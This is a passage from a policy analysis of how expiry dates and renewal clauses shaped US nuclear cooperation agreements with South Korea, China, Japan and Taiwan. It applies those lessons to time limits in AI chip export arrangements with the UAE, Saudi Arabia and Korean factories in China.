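The default rule determines *a* and *b*, which are what each country gets if the two don't agree on new terms. If the agreement then lapses, each country gets what it would have without licensed trade, which is worse for the side that depends more on the other. If the agreement continues automatically, each country gets what the present terms give it.

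Suppose a new deal is worth 100 points in total, and the two countries split equally whatever it adds to what they would have without it. If a lapse would leave the United States with 40 and a dependent partner with 10, the surplus is 50 and Washington can expect 65. If the old agreement instead continues automatically, on terms worth 30 to the United States and 60 to the partner, the surplus is only 10 and Washington can expect 35. Automatic continuation therefore lowers Washington's expected result by 30 points. Washington would also gain only 5 points by negotiating, so it will keep the old agreement if the effort of getting a new text through Congress outweighs that gain.

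An extension works like a short period of automatic continuation. Suppose a lapse would leave both sides with 10, while the present terms are worth 50 to the United States and 30 to its partner. If they negotiated under the threat of a lapse, they would split the gain equally. During an extension, the United States can expect 60.

Real negotiations are messier than the example. Governments bluff about their fallbacks, and a lapse that would barely hurt a foreign ministry might ruin a supplier. But the example shows that we should look in the record for who was better off without a deal.

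### Whether the deadline helped Washington

At a Senate hearing on nuclear agreements in general on 30 January 2014, before any of the three renewals was complete, Senator Tim Kaine suggested that partners' interest in a deal affected American leverage. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, replied, "It certainly can" (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Section 123*, 2015).

The deadline does not seem to have given Washington much power over South Korea. Seoul did not give way as March 2014 approached, and the two governments extended the old agreement. The Americans wanted and got what Duyeon Kim (2014), in *Beyond the Politics of the U.S.–South Korea 123 Agreement*, called "off-ramps", so that no clause would oblige them to approve enrichment or reprocessing by a set date. But Washington already had the right to refuse under the old agreement, and would have had it whatever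 the expiry date.

The date may have helped Seoul more. If the old agreement had continued automatically, Washington could have kept its terms and declined to discuss new ones. It wanted the guarantees in the 1978 law, but it had managed without them for more than thirty years. Because the agreement was going to lapse, the Americans had to negotiate, and South Korea used the talks to win easier exports and more freedom for its laboratories. Seoul's later request for a shorter term suggests that its negotiators saw a deadline as useful.

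In China's case, the deadline probably put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, because American companies were partway through building reactors there. The United States still got tighter rules for its technology exports, though China got looser consent terms in the same agreement. The tighter export rules are the best evidence in the three cases that a renewal can improve the supplier's terms.

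Senators had also hoped to use the renewal as leverage against Chinese reactor sales to Pakistan. In January 2014 Robert Menendez, then the committee's chairman, asked what consequences China should face for the sales. The State Department answered in writing that the subject would come up again when the new agreement reached Congress. The subject did come up, but Congress let the agreement take effect without a condition about Pakistan.

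The United States obtained no new treaty terms from Japan. At the 2014 hearing, Henry Sokolski testified that the State Department saw no need to reopen Japan's agreement, though it was insisting on new terms for South Korea. He urged lawmakers to call for renegotiation anyway. He accepted that the two governments might leave the text unchanged, but thought the talks would push Japan to explain its plutonium plans. In the bargaining example, Japan is the partner that already has 60 points.

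Taiwan offers better support for the claim that expiry gives Washington leverage. Its 1972 agreement was also about to run out, and in the replacement it accepted a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing. American companies had supplied all of Taiwan's reactors, and the United States supplied all the fuel. Taiwan also needed the agreement to buy from anyone else. Because of its unusual diplomatic status, IAEA inspections there depend on a three-way arrangement with the United States that lasts only as long as the nuclear agreement. If the agreement had lapsed, the IAEA could have kept inspecting what was already there but could not have applied safeguards to anything new, so trade that required safeguards would have stopped.

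Marvin Fertel, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, told the committee that this gave Washington "unusual leverage" and made Taiwan a poor model for other countries. Sharon Squassoni agreed that Taiwan was a special case, pointing out that it planned to phase out nuclear power and so was giving up something it hardly needed. So it is hard to say how much the deadline achieved. At most, Taiwan shows that an expiry date can be powerful when the partner has no alternative, and South Korea, China and Japan all had more options than Taiwan.

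Some expiry dates drew very little attention. Fertel listed agreements with Peru, Bangladesh and Colombia that had expired in 2012 and 2013. None of the three countries had a nuclear power station, so a lapse did neither side much harm, and neither had reason to offer concessions to prevent one.

### Other explanations of the outcomes

Whether a country could already reprocess spent fuel explains who received consent better than the deadlines do. Japan and China had the technology when Washington gave them advance consent. South Korea lacked it and did not receive advance consent. Russia had the technology but still had to ask each time, so having it seems to have been necessary for advance consent but not sufficient.

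The usual economic argument against new enrichment plants was weaker for South Korea than for other countries. Poneman told the senators that a 2003 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found an enrichment plant worthwhile only for a country with roughly 25,000 megawatts of nuclear power. He said South Korea was the only country in that range that did not already enrich uranium commercially. Washington's refusal therefore depended mainly on the proliferation risk and the precedent that approval would set.

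Alliance politics shaped the talks with Seoul more than their result. According to Kim, South Korea asked before negotiations began for a senior American negotiator with political influence and knowledge of Korea. Washington appointed a senior official, but one who specialized in non-proliferation. President Park Geun-hye then raised the agreement with several American visitors in early 2013, including Secretary of State John Kerry, whom she asked for a "creative approach". She raised it again in May in a speech to Congress.

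South Koreans tended to see American consent as a test of trust between allies, while American officials saw a technical negotiation that would set an example for other countries. The alliance gave both governments a strong reason to avoid a lapse and find a compromise that President Park could present as a success. But the alliance cannot explain the terms on reprocessing, because Washington gave conditional advance consent to China, a rival, and withheld it from South Korea.

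Commercial interest also explains only part of what happened. It explains why American companies and their supporters in Congress wanted no interruption, especially in China. But if sales had come first, Washington would have had little reason to refuse a customer as large as South Korea.

Senators also disagreed about how much money was at stake. Edward Markey released an analysis of every export licence issued under nuclear agreements since 1996. He said that sales of reactor technology accounted for less than 1 per cent of the industry's profits and that 86 per cent of the exports were fuel. These figures suggest that most of the industry could have survived a lapse. They are less informative about the companies that depended on a few large contracts, which had the most reason to lobby.

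The growth of other suppliers weakened Washington's position everywhere. Between 1994 and 2008 the US share of world exports of reactors and components fell from 11 to 7 per cent, and its share of nuclear fuel exports fell from 29 to 10 per cent. In April 2013 eight national security figures, including the former defence secretary William Cohen, wrote to Obama about this decline and argued that buyers with so many alternatives would not accept onerous American conditions.

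South Korea had less choice of nuclear suppliers than China because 19 of its 23 operating reactors used American technology. Other suppliers mattered least in Japan, because its most valuable US approvals covered nuclear material it already had.

Nephew found the same pattern among newer partners. The United Arab Emirates wanted American technology enough to give up enrichment, and its officials later said the risk of losing access discouraged them from changing their minds. Saudi Arabia also wanted the technology but refused to give up enrichment.

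Sokolski thought Washington was pressing the wrong countries. He told the committee that the United States should persuade other suppliers to demand the same conditions, so that customers could not escape them by buying elsewhere. In 2010 he and fifteen others had asked Obama to withhold federal loan guarantees from the French utility EDF unless France adopted the terms that the Emirates had accepted. Common conditions among suppliers would lower the partner's fallback in the bargaining example. If the American fallback is 40, cutting the partner's from 40 to 10 raises the American share from 50 to 65, without any deadline.

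The idea is sound but hard to carry out. In 2004, Washington proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group ban transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without working plants. After seven years of negotiation, the group agreed to stricter criteria but not a ban. Russia and China, which Fertel considered the most aggressive competitors, also needed American loans less than EDF did.

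### Fixed and open-ended terms

Taiwan's new agreement had no expiry date, and this started the argument about duration at the 2014 hearing. Bob Corker, then the committee's senior Republican, liked the agreement's ban on enrichment but objected that Congress would never review the agreement again. He warned that open-ended terms "should not become common practice".

Squassoni showed that automatic renewal was already spreading. Agreements from before 1978, such as South Korea's and Taiwan's, generally had a fixed term. By 2014, those with Australia, Canada, Euratom, Switzerland and Turkey renewed every five years unless someone objected, and India's renewed every ten. She compared these clauses to advance consent because in both cases the executive made one decision where the law had seemed to call for several.

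Squassoni also pointed out that Congress receives a new proliferation assessment when an agreement is renewed, even if no terms change. The executive has had to send one with each new agreement since 1978. Taiwan had reportedly pursued nuclear weapons in secret from the 1960s into the 1980s, but its old agreement predated the requirement, so Congress did not receive an assessment of Taiwan until 2014. She suggested requiring new assessments at regular intervals, even for agreements that never expire.

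Senators also worried that a friendly government might not last. Markey recalled that the Ford and Carter administrations had planned to sell six power reactors to the Shah of Iran, who fell from power in 1979. Corker said that regions that look stable when an agreement begins might not stay that way.

Thomas Countryman said that a lapse in the Taiwan agreement would disrupt IAEA inspections there. More generally, the executive branch argued that American agreements contain stricter conditions than other suppliers require, so the United States benefits from keeping them in force. Poneman added that changing the rules too often would make the country look unreliable. Fertel said it already looked unreliable, because it finished renewals so late that foreign customers doubted whether supplies would continue. If he was right, a supplier that uses a deadline as a threat may weaken its position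 at the next deadline, because customers will have found alternatives.

The United States also does not need an end date to stop trade. It signed a fifty-year agreement with South Africa in 1957, but cooperation ended in the 1970s after evidence emerged of a South African weapons programme. In 2018 it restricted exports to China, although its agreement with China had decades left to run.

The power to stop trade does not replace a scheduled review, because somebody still has to notice a problem and decide to act. Under an open-ended agreement, that is usually the executive alone. The lack of a scheduled review matters most where the United States has given advance consent. In 1988, GAO objected that the advance approvals given to Japan would leave the United States to rely on monitoring and, in an extreme case, on termination or suspension. Since the Japan agreement's first term ended in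 2018, no date has obliged anyone in Washington to look at those approvals again.

The review that senators wanted to protect was weak. Kaine got Countryman to confirm that Congress had never rejected any of the 23 agreements then in force, though Poneman pointed out that Congress had suspended China's after the 1989 killings. Corker wanted an approval vote for any agreement that did not ban enrichment and reprocessing. Sokolski supported a vote by a fixed date. Fertel feared the added delay and uncertainty would help foreign competitors, whose governments could offer financing and even take back spent fuel.

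Corker also asked whether partners might accept ten-year agreements more easily than thirty-year ones. Poneman preferred to keep the agreements long but saw some use for a shorter promise within them. A country that would not renounce enrichment forever might do so for ten years if it could then reconsider. The longer agreement would keep the controls on exported material in force while the two sides argued about the promise. But the partner could ask for something in return every ten years.

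Nephew proposed in 2020 to rely less on such promises, since a government can withdraw them. He recommended giving inspectors more access and creating sanctions for countries that start pursuing enrichment or reprocessing after concluding an agreement. Washington could impose sanctions whenever the problem arose, without waiting for a renewal, but it has often been reluctant to punish partners.

### The terms that followed

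Countryman told the committee in 2014 that the administration and its partners were generally seeking longer or open-ended agreements, but the two he presented the following year had firm time limits. Congress wanted a ceiling and Seoul wanted a shorter term, and both preferences probably had some influence.

Renewal clauses still appeal to officials because, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* explains, they avoid both renegotiation and another submission to Congress. The next agreement due to expire without such a clause was Egypt's, in December 2021.

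The Saudi agreement of 2026 suggests that Washington may find it easier to make demands before an agreement starts than when it ends. Lee, Kim and Madhani (2026), in *Trump submits civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress for review*, report that the day after the signing, Trump added the condition that Saudi Arabia establish normal relations with Israel. He could demand this because no trade had begun and no American company had a half-built reactor to protect, much as in China before 1998. Saudi Arabia had not agreed to the condition when the text went to Congress in August, and it could still look for another supplier.

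Congress has since shown more interest in preventing lapses. PolicyRisk's *Title 42*, a summary of US law, describes a provision requiring the secretary of state to try to renew or renegotiate agreements expiring within ten years of 18 December 2025. The secretary must also report to Congress within a year on the countries concerned. The first term of South Korea's agreement ends in November 2035, a few weeks inside that period. The agreement can renew once for five years, so the State Department could argue that it expires too late to be covered. If the department does treat it as covered, Seoul will have a reason to ask for new talks well before the consultations due in 2032.

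## Time limits in AI compute agreements

The United States also limits how long some foreign buyers may receive advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets most of these limits through export rules and licences. No law requires an agreement before chips are exported, as Section 123 does for reactors, and Congress has no fixed period for reviewing any deal that is made. AI compute agreements, which are arrangements or licences that let a foreign country or company obtain large numbers of chips on stated conditions, are therefore quicker to make and easier to undo than nuclear agreements.

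### The Emirati quota and the rule that followed

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement on chips. The Malay Mail, citing two people familiar with the agreement, reported that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. The rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle for data centres they might build in the Emirates. For every data centre G42 built in the Emirates, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. Under the draft, a working group would later decide which chips counted as advanced and what security they needed.

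In July 2026, the Commerce Department described the agreement as final (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The governments have not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the final version kept the yearly quota or either end date.

The department's rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July 2026 and contains no yearly quota. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), along with the companies' subsidiaries, may now receive advanced chips without a licence. These approvals have no end date. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same access, but their approval "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

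That gives the two companies about nine months. According to the rule's introduction, they must become US companies by the deadline or apply again. The commerce secretary would then decide within thirty days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not define a US company. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) ("Wall Street Journal: G42 Considers Selling Shares to American Investors") reported that G42 might sell some of its shares, which may or may not be enough to make it a US company. Read literally, the expiry clause applies even if G42 becomes one, so the company needs BIS to act either way.

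Saudi Arabia has no published agreement like the Emirates'. In May 2025 Trump announced $600 billion of Saudi commitments, including large chip purchases. That November the Commerce Department said it had authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Export licences normally last four years under the department's regulations, and neither government has published a longer-term Saudi quota or an end date for one. Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group of countries that the Emirates joined in July, as Freifeld noted, so Saudi companies still need licences. They can now cite the Emirates' terms to argue for similar treatment, as South Korea cited Japan's in its nuclear talks with the US.

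### A plan for very large purchases

The Commerce Department also considered setting terms for large buyers everywhere, in a draft rule that it sent for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the department considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, which appeared before the withdrawal, also described possible on-site inspections for the largest buyers and a simpler process for orders of up to 1,000 chips.

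BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* pointed out that the department never published the draft. Nobody can therefore check its wording, but press accounts of it mention no time limit. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the notice of withdrawal gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the administration was probably divided over how to pursue AI dominance while protecting national security.

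The reported conditions would have applied before any chips left the United States. In the nuclear cases too, Washington found it easiest to make demands before trade began.

BIS brought back wider licensing in November 2026 without those investment conditions. Its rule restored licence requirements for many countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also removed most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce since that May. A buyer planning around the 2025 system would have seen it abandoned within four months, so a permission's stated term may matter less than how long the policy behind it lasts.

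### Yearly licences for South Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American machinery. In 2023 the United States gave their Chinese plants open-ended permission to receive this machinery as "validated end-users". In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that this status would end at the end of the year. The companies now need annual licences to install American equipment there, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. These permissions cover chipmaking tools, not AI chips, but they are the clearest example of Washington replacing advance consent with regular requests, which it has never done to Japan.

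The yearly licences did not cover everything the companies wanted. SK Hynix asked to ship more American equipment to its factory in Dalian, arguing that higher output there would help pay for new plants in New York, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, had planned to invest about $45 billion in two plants and made the project conditional on approval. Commerce officials worried that the equipment would expand or upgrade production in China, according to Lee's *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026).

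On 4 December 2026, two people familiar with the matter said Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. The licences still had not come through, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One of the sources also blamed a weaker market for the type of memory Solidigm makes, so the lack of licences may not have been the only reason. Still, neither side got what it wanted from the other. Washington could withhold the licences by leaving the application unanswered, without refusing it or waiting for an expiry date, as it could with South Korea's requests under the 1972 nuclear agreement.

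The table sets out the time limits as they stood in early December 2026.

| Permission | End date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US–Emirati framework of May 2025 | Reported as at least 2027, perhaps 2030; text unpublished | Unknown |
| G42 and Core42, chips without a licence | 6 April 2027 | Lapses |
| Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, chips without a licence | None | Continues until BIS changes the rule |
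| Saudi buyers | No long-term agreement published; ordinary licences normally last four years | Each licence lapses |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, American tools for factories in China | Yearly | Lapses |

### What would remain after three years of deliveries

A reactor can run for sixty years, and the plutonium it produces lasts far longer. Chips wear out or become too slow to justify the cost of their electricity within a few years, so a buyer who loses access to new chips falls behind much sooner than one who loses access to new reactors. An example based on the reported Emirati quota shows how quickly.

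Suppose a supplier delivers 500,000 of the newest chips to a country at the start of each year for three years, then does not renew the agreement. Suppose also that each chip stops working after five years, although a buyer with no replacements might keep its chips running longer.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the speed of chips used for machine learning had doubled about every 2.3 years. At that rate, the worth of a chip compared with a new one is:

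worth = 2^(−age in years ÷ 2.3)

A chip is therefore worth 0.740 of a new one after one year, 0.547 after two, 0.405 after three and 0.300 after four. In Year 4 the buyer has three batches, aged one, two and three years, which together are worth 500,000 × (0.740 + 0.547 + 0.405), or about 846,000 new chips. The last two columns compare this total with that of a buyer whose deliveries continue at 500,000 a year.

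| Year | Chips running | Worth in that year's new chips | Worth if deliveries continue | Share of that the buyer has without renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 870,000 | 870,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 1,500,000 | 1,144,000 | 1,144,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 1,500,000 | 846,000 | 1,346,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 1,500,000 | 626,000 | 1,496,000 | 42% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 352,000 | 1,496,000 | 24% |
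| 7 | 500,000 | 150,000 | 1,496,000 | 10% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1,496,000 | 0% |

When the deal ends after Year 3, all 1.5 million chips keep running for another two years, and 60 per cent of their total running time is still to come. A buyer who wanted the chips for one large project could therefore finish it without renewal, but one trying to keep up with competitors would, by Year 5, have well under half the computing power that renewal would have given them.

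The expiry date therefore puts more pressure on a buyer with long-term ambitions, and the pressure keeps growing for several years after that date. It would grow faster if chips improved faster. If chip speed doubled every year, the share in Year 4 would be 47 per cent instead of 63.

The example also shows why yearly deliveries may give the supplier more power than the end date. Hussain (2026) suggests in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* that Washington could make each year's imports depend on the Emirates' cooperation with its rules, including location tracking and reports on the chips after each shipment. Withholding the second delivery would leave the buyer with 57 per cent less computing power than it expected that year. Once deliveries reached their full level in Year 5, withholding one would leave it with 33 per cent less. A supplier that wants better security should therefore ask for it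 early, before the buyer has a large stock of chips.

### Support and substitutes

A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a supplier can eventually stop it by withholding fuel, unless the owner finds another source. An AI chip needs electricity and cooling, which the Emirates can provide themselves. The owner will also want spare parts and software updates. American licence requirements cover the hardware and some of the software and technology for these chips, so a lapse could make support harder to get, but it would not switch the chips off.

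The South Korean factories are closer to reactors in this respect. Their machines need parts and servicing, and a factory that cannot install new equipment falls behind one that can. According to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026), the two companies have responded by spending more on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027, even as future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. They also have commercial reasons to upgrade, including competition and demand from AI, according to Kommersant. But an uncertain yearly licence gives any company a reason to buy while it can, so short terms might bring spending forward even when a government wants to limit a factory's capacity.

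Chip buyers have fewer alternatives than reactor buyers had. In 2015, China could choose among American, Russian, French and South Korean reactors. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware judged that anyone training new AI models had to buy American chips, though there were alternatives for running finished models. The Emirates therefore look more like Taiwan than China, since Taiwan accepted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing when it had no other supplier.

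The position may not last, because companies in China and elsewhere are developing competing chips. A buyer can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips. The July rule would not prevent G42 from renting time in an American company's data centre after G42's own approval lapsed, though other rules might. Washington can probably get more from an expiry date in 2027 than from one in 2035, but that depends on how fast rival chips improve.

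### What the buyer keeps

In nuclear trade, suppliers most need to settle the terms for separated plutonium, because the partner can keep it after an agreement ends. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trained model, a file of numbers called weights that its owner can copy and run on other chips.

The nuclear agreements extend American conditions to plutonium that a partner makes with American fuel or equipment. The July rule for the Emirates has no similar provision for models trained on American chips. The Biden administration's 2025 system created an export control category for model weights, but BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Even if Washington had attached conditions to the weights, it could not have enforced them the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the records but cannot show that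 nobody has copied a file.

Even if a supplier had the right to demand the chips back, the buyer would still have the trained model and any copies of it. A supplier that wants to limit what a buyer trains, or who may use the result, has to settle those limits before training starts.

However, time helps the supplier more with models than with plutonium. Plutonium from the 1980s would still work in a bomb, while a model that leads its field today will probably be ordinary in two years. But a model keeps any dangerous abilities after a better one appears. It could still help someone break into computer systems, for example, although defenders may have fixed the particular weaknesses it can exploit.

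Skills last longer than chips or models. Chinese companies learned to build their own versions of the AP1000 through a contract for four reactors. Engineers who have built and run a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips will know how to build the next one, with whatever chips they can buy. The supplier can't take that knowledge back when the agreement expires, so it has to decide at the start whether to share it.

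### Writing the time limit

The nuclear cases and the chip example suggest several ways to write a better time limit. The suggestions here are inferences from that evidence, except where someone is named.

The twenty or thirty years typical of a nuclear agreement would be far too long for a chip quota. Two or three years would suit it better, because by then the buyer's first chips are worth only about half as much as new ones and the buyer has reason to want more. But a data centre's buildings and power supply last for decades, and its owners need to know the security rules before they build. Governments could sign a long agreement on sites, security and inspection, and set chip quotas within it for a few years at a time. Poneman saw some use for a similar structure in nuclear agreements, with a ten-year promise not to enrich uranium inside a longer treaty.

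When an agreement expires, the default should differ for chip deliveries and security duties. As the bargaining example in the nuclear cases showed, automatic continuation protects whichever side already has the terms it wants. For new chips, that is usually the buyer, so a supplier that wants to bargain should have deliveries end at expiry unless both sides renew. Security duties on chips already delivered should continue automatically.

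Stopping deliveries completely may be too drastic a threat to be believable. The United States and South Korea extended their agreement in 2014 because a lapse would have hurt both countries. A chip deal could instead cut deliveries by half if the two governments failed to agree on renewal. In the example, the buyer would then have computing power in Year 4 equal to that of 1,096,000 new chips, or 81 per cent of what it would have with renewal. The buyer would notice the loss, but the supplier could let it happen without wrecking the partnership.

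The Emirati rule also makes a lapse more believable because its expiry date applies to G42 and Core42 but not to the eight American companies. Washington could let the date pass without disrupting most American business in the country, whereas a lapse in China in 2015 would have hurt American companies with half-built reactors. Some American companies could still be affected. The rule requires approval for the company that receives the chips and everyone who uses them, so a data centre that G42 owned and an American company rented could still need a licence for new chips after April 2027. Nvidia would also lose sales.

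Some terms, like the yearly lists in China's 2015 nuclear agreement, need revision more often than the agreement itself. Chip deals need such revisions more than reactor deals do, because a quota of 500,000 "advanced" chips allows more computing power whenever the manufacturer releases a new model. At the Epoch AI rate, the third year's delivery in the example is 83 per cent more powerful than the first, with the same number of chips. Negotiators could avoid some of this growth by setting the quota in units of computing power, and could then use the yearly revision to raise the limit deliberately. They should also publish the lists, which the United States and China did not do.

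American rules already contain something close to surviving obligations. Since 19 November 2026, exporters and resellers have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach it.

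Morrison Foerster explains that this control can apply after the original export. If someone resells or transfers chips within the country, or a transfer changes their use from a permitted one to serving Chinese customers above the threshold, the new use may require a licence, even if the holder took no part in the first sale. The control also appears to apply to G42, because the July rule left BIS's restrictions on particular uses in place for approved companies. G42's possible Chinese customers were a main reason its earlier licences were contentious, and the November rule covers them without relying on the April deadline.

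Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The penalty is a loss of future chips, since BIS cannot easily take back the ones they already have. That should work well against owners who plan to expand, but it would do little to those who already have enough chips. To cover them, an agreement would need inspection rights that last as long as the chips do. Five to seven years of inspections would be a small burden compared with the permanent duties on plutonium.

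Finally, the governments should settle the most important questions before the first delivery. The 2025 draft for the Emirates left the definition of an advanced chip and the security requirements to a working group. South Korea's High Level Bilateral Commission, which had no duty to decide anything, stopped meeting after its third session. If negotiators do need a working group, they can set a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For example, the buyer could receive no new model of chip until the group had agreed how to protect it, which would give the buyer a reason to push for an agreement.

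### Objections to short terms

Investors need to know that they will have chips for the data centres they finance. Hussain notes that the Emirates lack long-term certainty about securing advanced chips, although they have promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. A bank that lends for a power station and a data centre may hesitate if the right to import chips ends in nine months. Countryman made much the same argument for a thirty-year nuclear agreement with China. Solidigm's decision shows that the supplier can lose too, since uncertainty over Dalian was probably one reason New York lost its factories.

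This is a good objection to very short terms, but a long term would provide less certainty than it seems to. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and could change it the same way. The approvals for Amazon and the Emirati government have no end date, yet they are less secure than Japan's consent to reprocess, which a treaty protects. Investors might gain more from a promise of a year's notice before any cut than from a distant expiry date. Such a promise would leave the supplier less free to respond to a sudden problem, so it would need an exception for diversion.

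Buyers may also turn to rivals. Tom's Hardware argued that customers had an incentive to find alternatives to American chips when they had to pay extra for them under rules that might change at any time. Fertel had given a similar warning about late nuclear renewals. In a related complaint about South Korea, Lee says Washington is placing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. China's state-run *Global Times* has urged those companies to resist American pressure.

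For now, this objection is weaker for training chips than it was for reactors, because buyers have worse alternatives to turn to. But buyers start looking for alternatives long before they switch. A supplier that demands something new at every renewal may get it two or three times and then find that the buyer no longer needs that supplier. The supplier would do better to state its conditions at the start and use renewals to check whether the buyer has met them.

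The last objection is that renewal may become routine. Congress has never rejected a nuclear agreement, and BIS may find it just as hard to refuse a company that has met the same deadline every year. The Emirati case shows how a government can give itself fewer chances to object. Before July, officials could argue over each licence for a company like G42. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule would leave no room for debate within the administration.

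One such occasion recurs at the expiry date, but it involves fewer people than a nuclear renewal. The commerce secretary decides after consulting two colleagues, and Congress need not receive an assessment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has questioned whether the administration can judge G42 impartially. She said that the Emirati royal behind the company had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, which she called a Trump crypto company.

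The April deadline may also be tied to the wrong requirement. Becoming a US company would help somewhat by making G42 easier to sue, inspect and punish under American law, but it would not show that the company had protected its chips or turned away Chinese military customers. If BIS extends the approval, it could make the renewal more than a formality by publishing the security measures it had asked G42 to take and whether G42 had taken them. The July rule does not require BIS to publish either.
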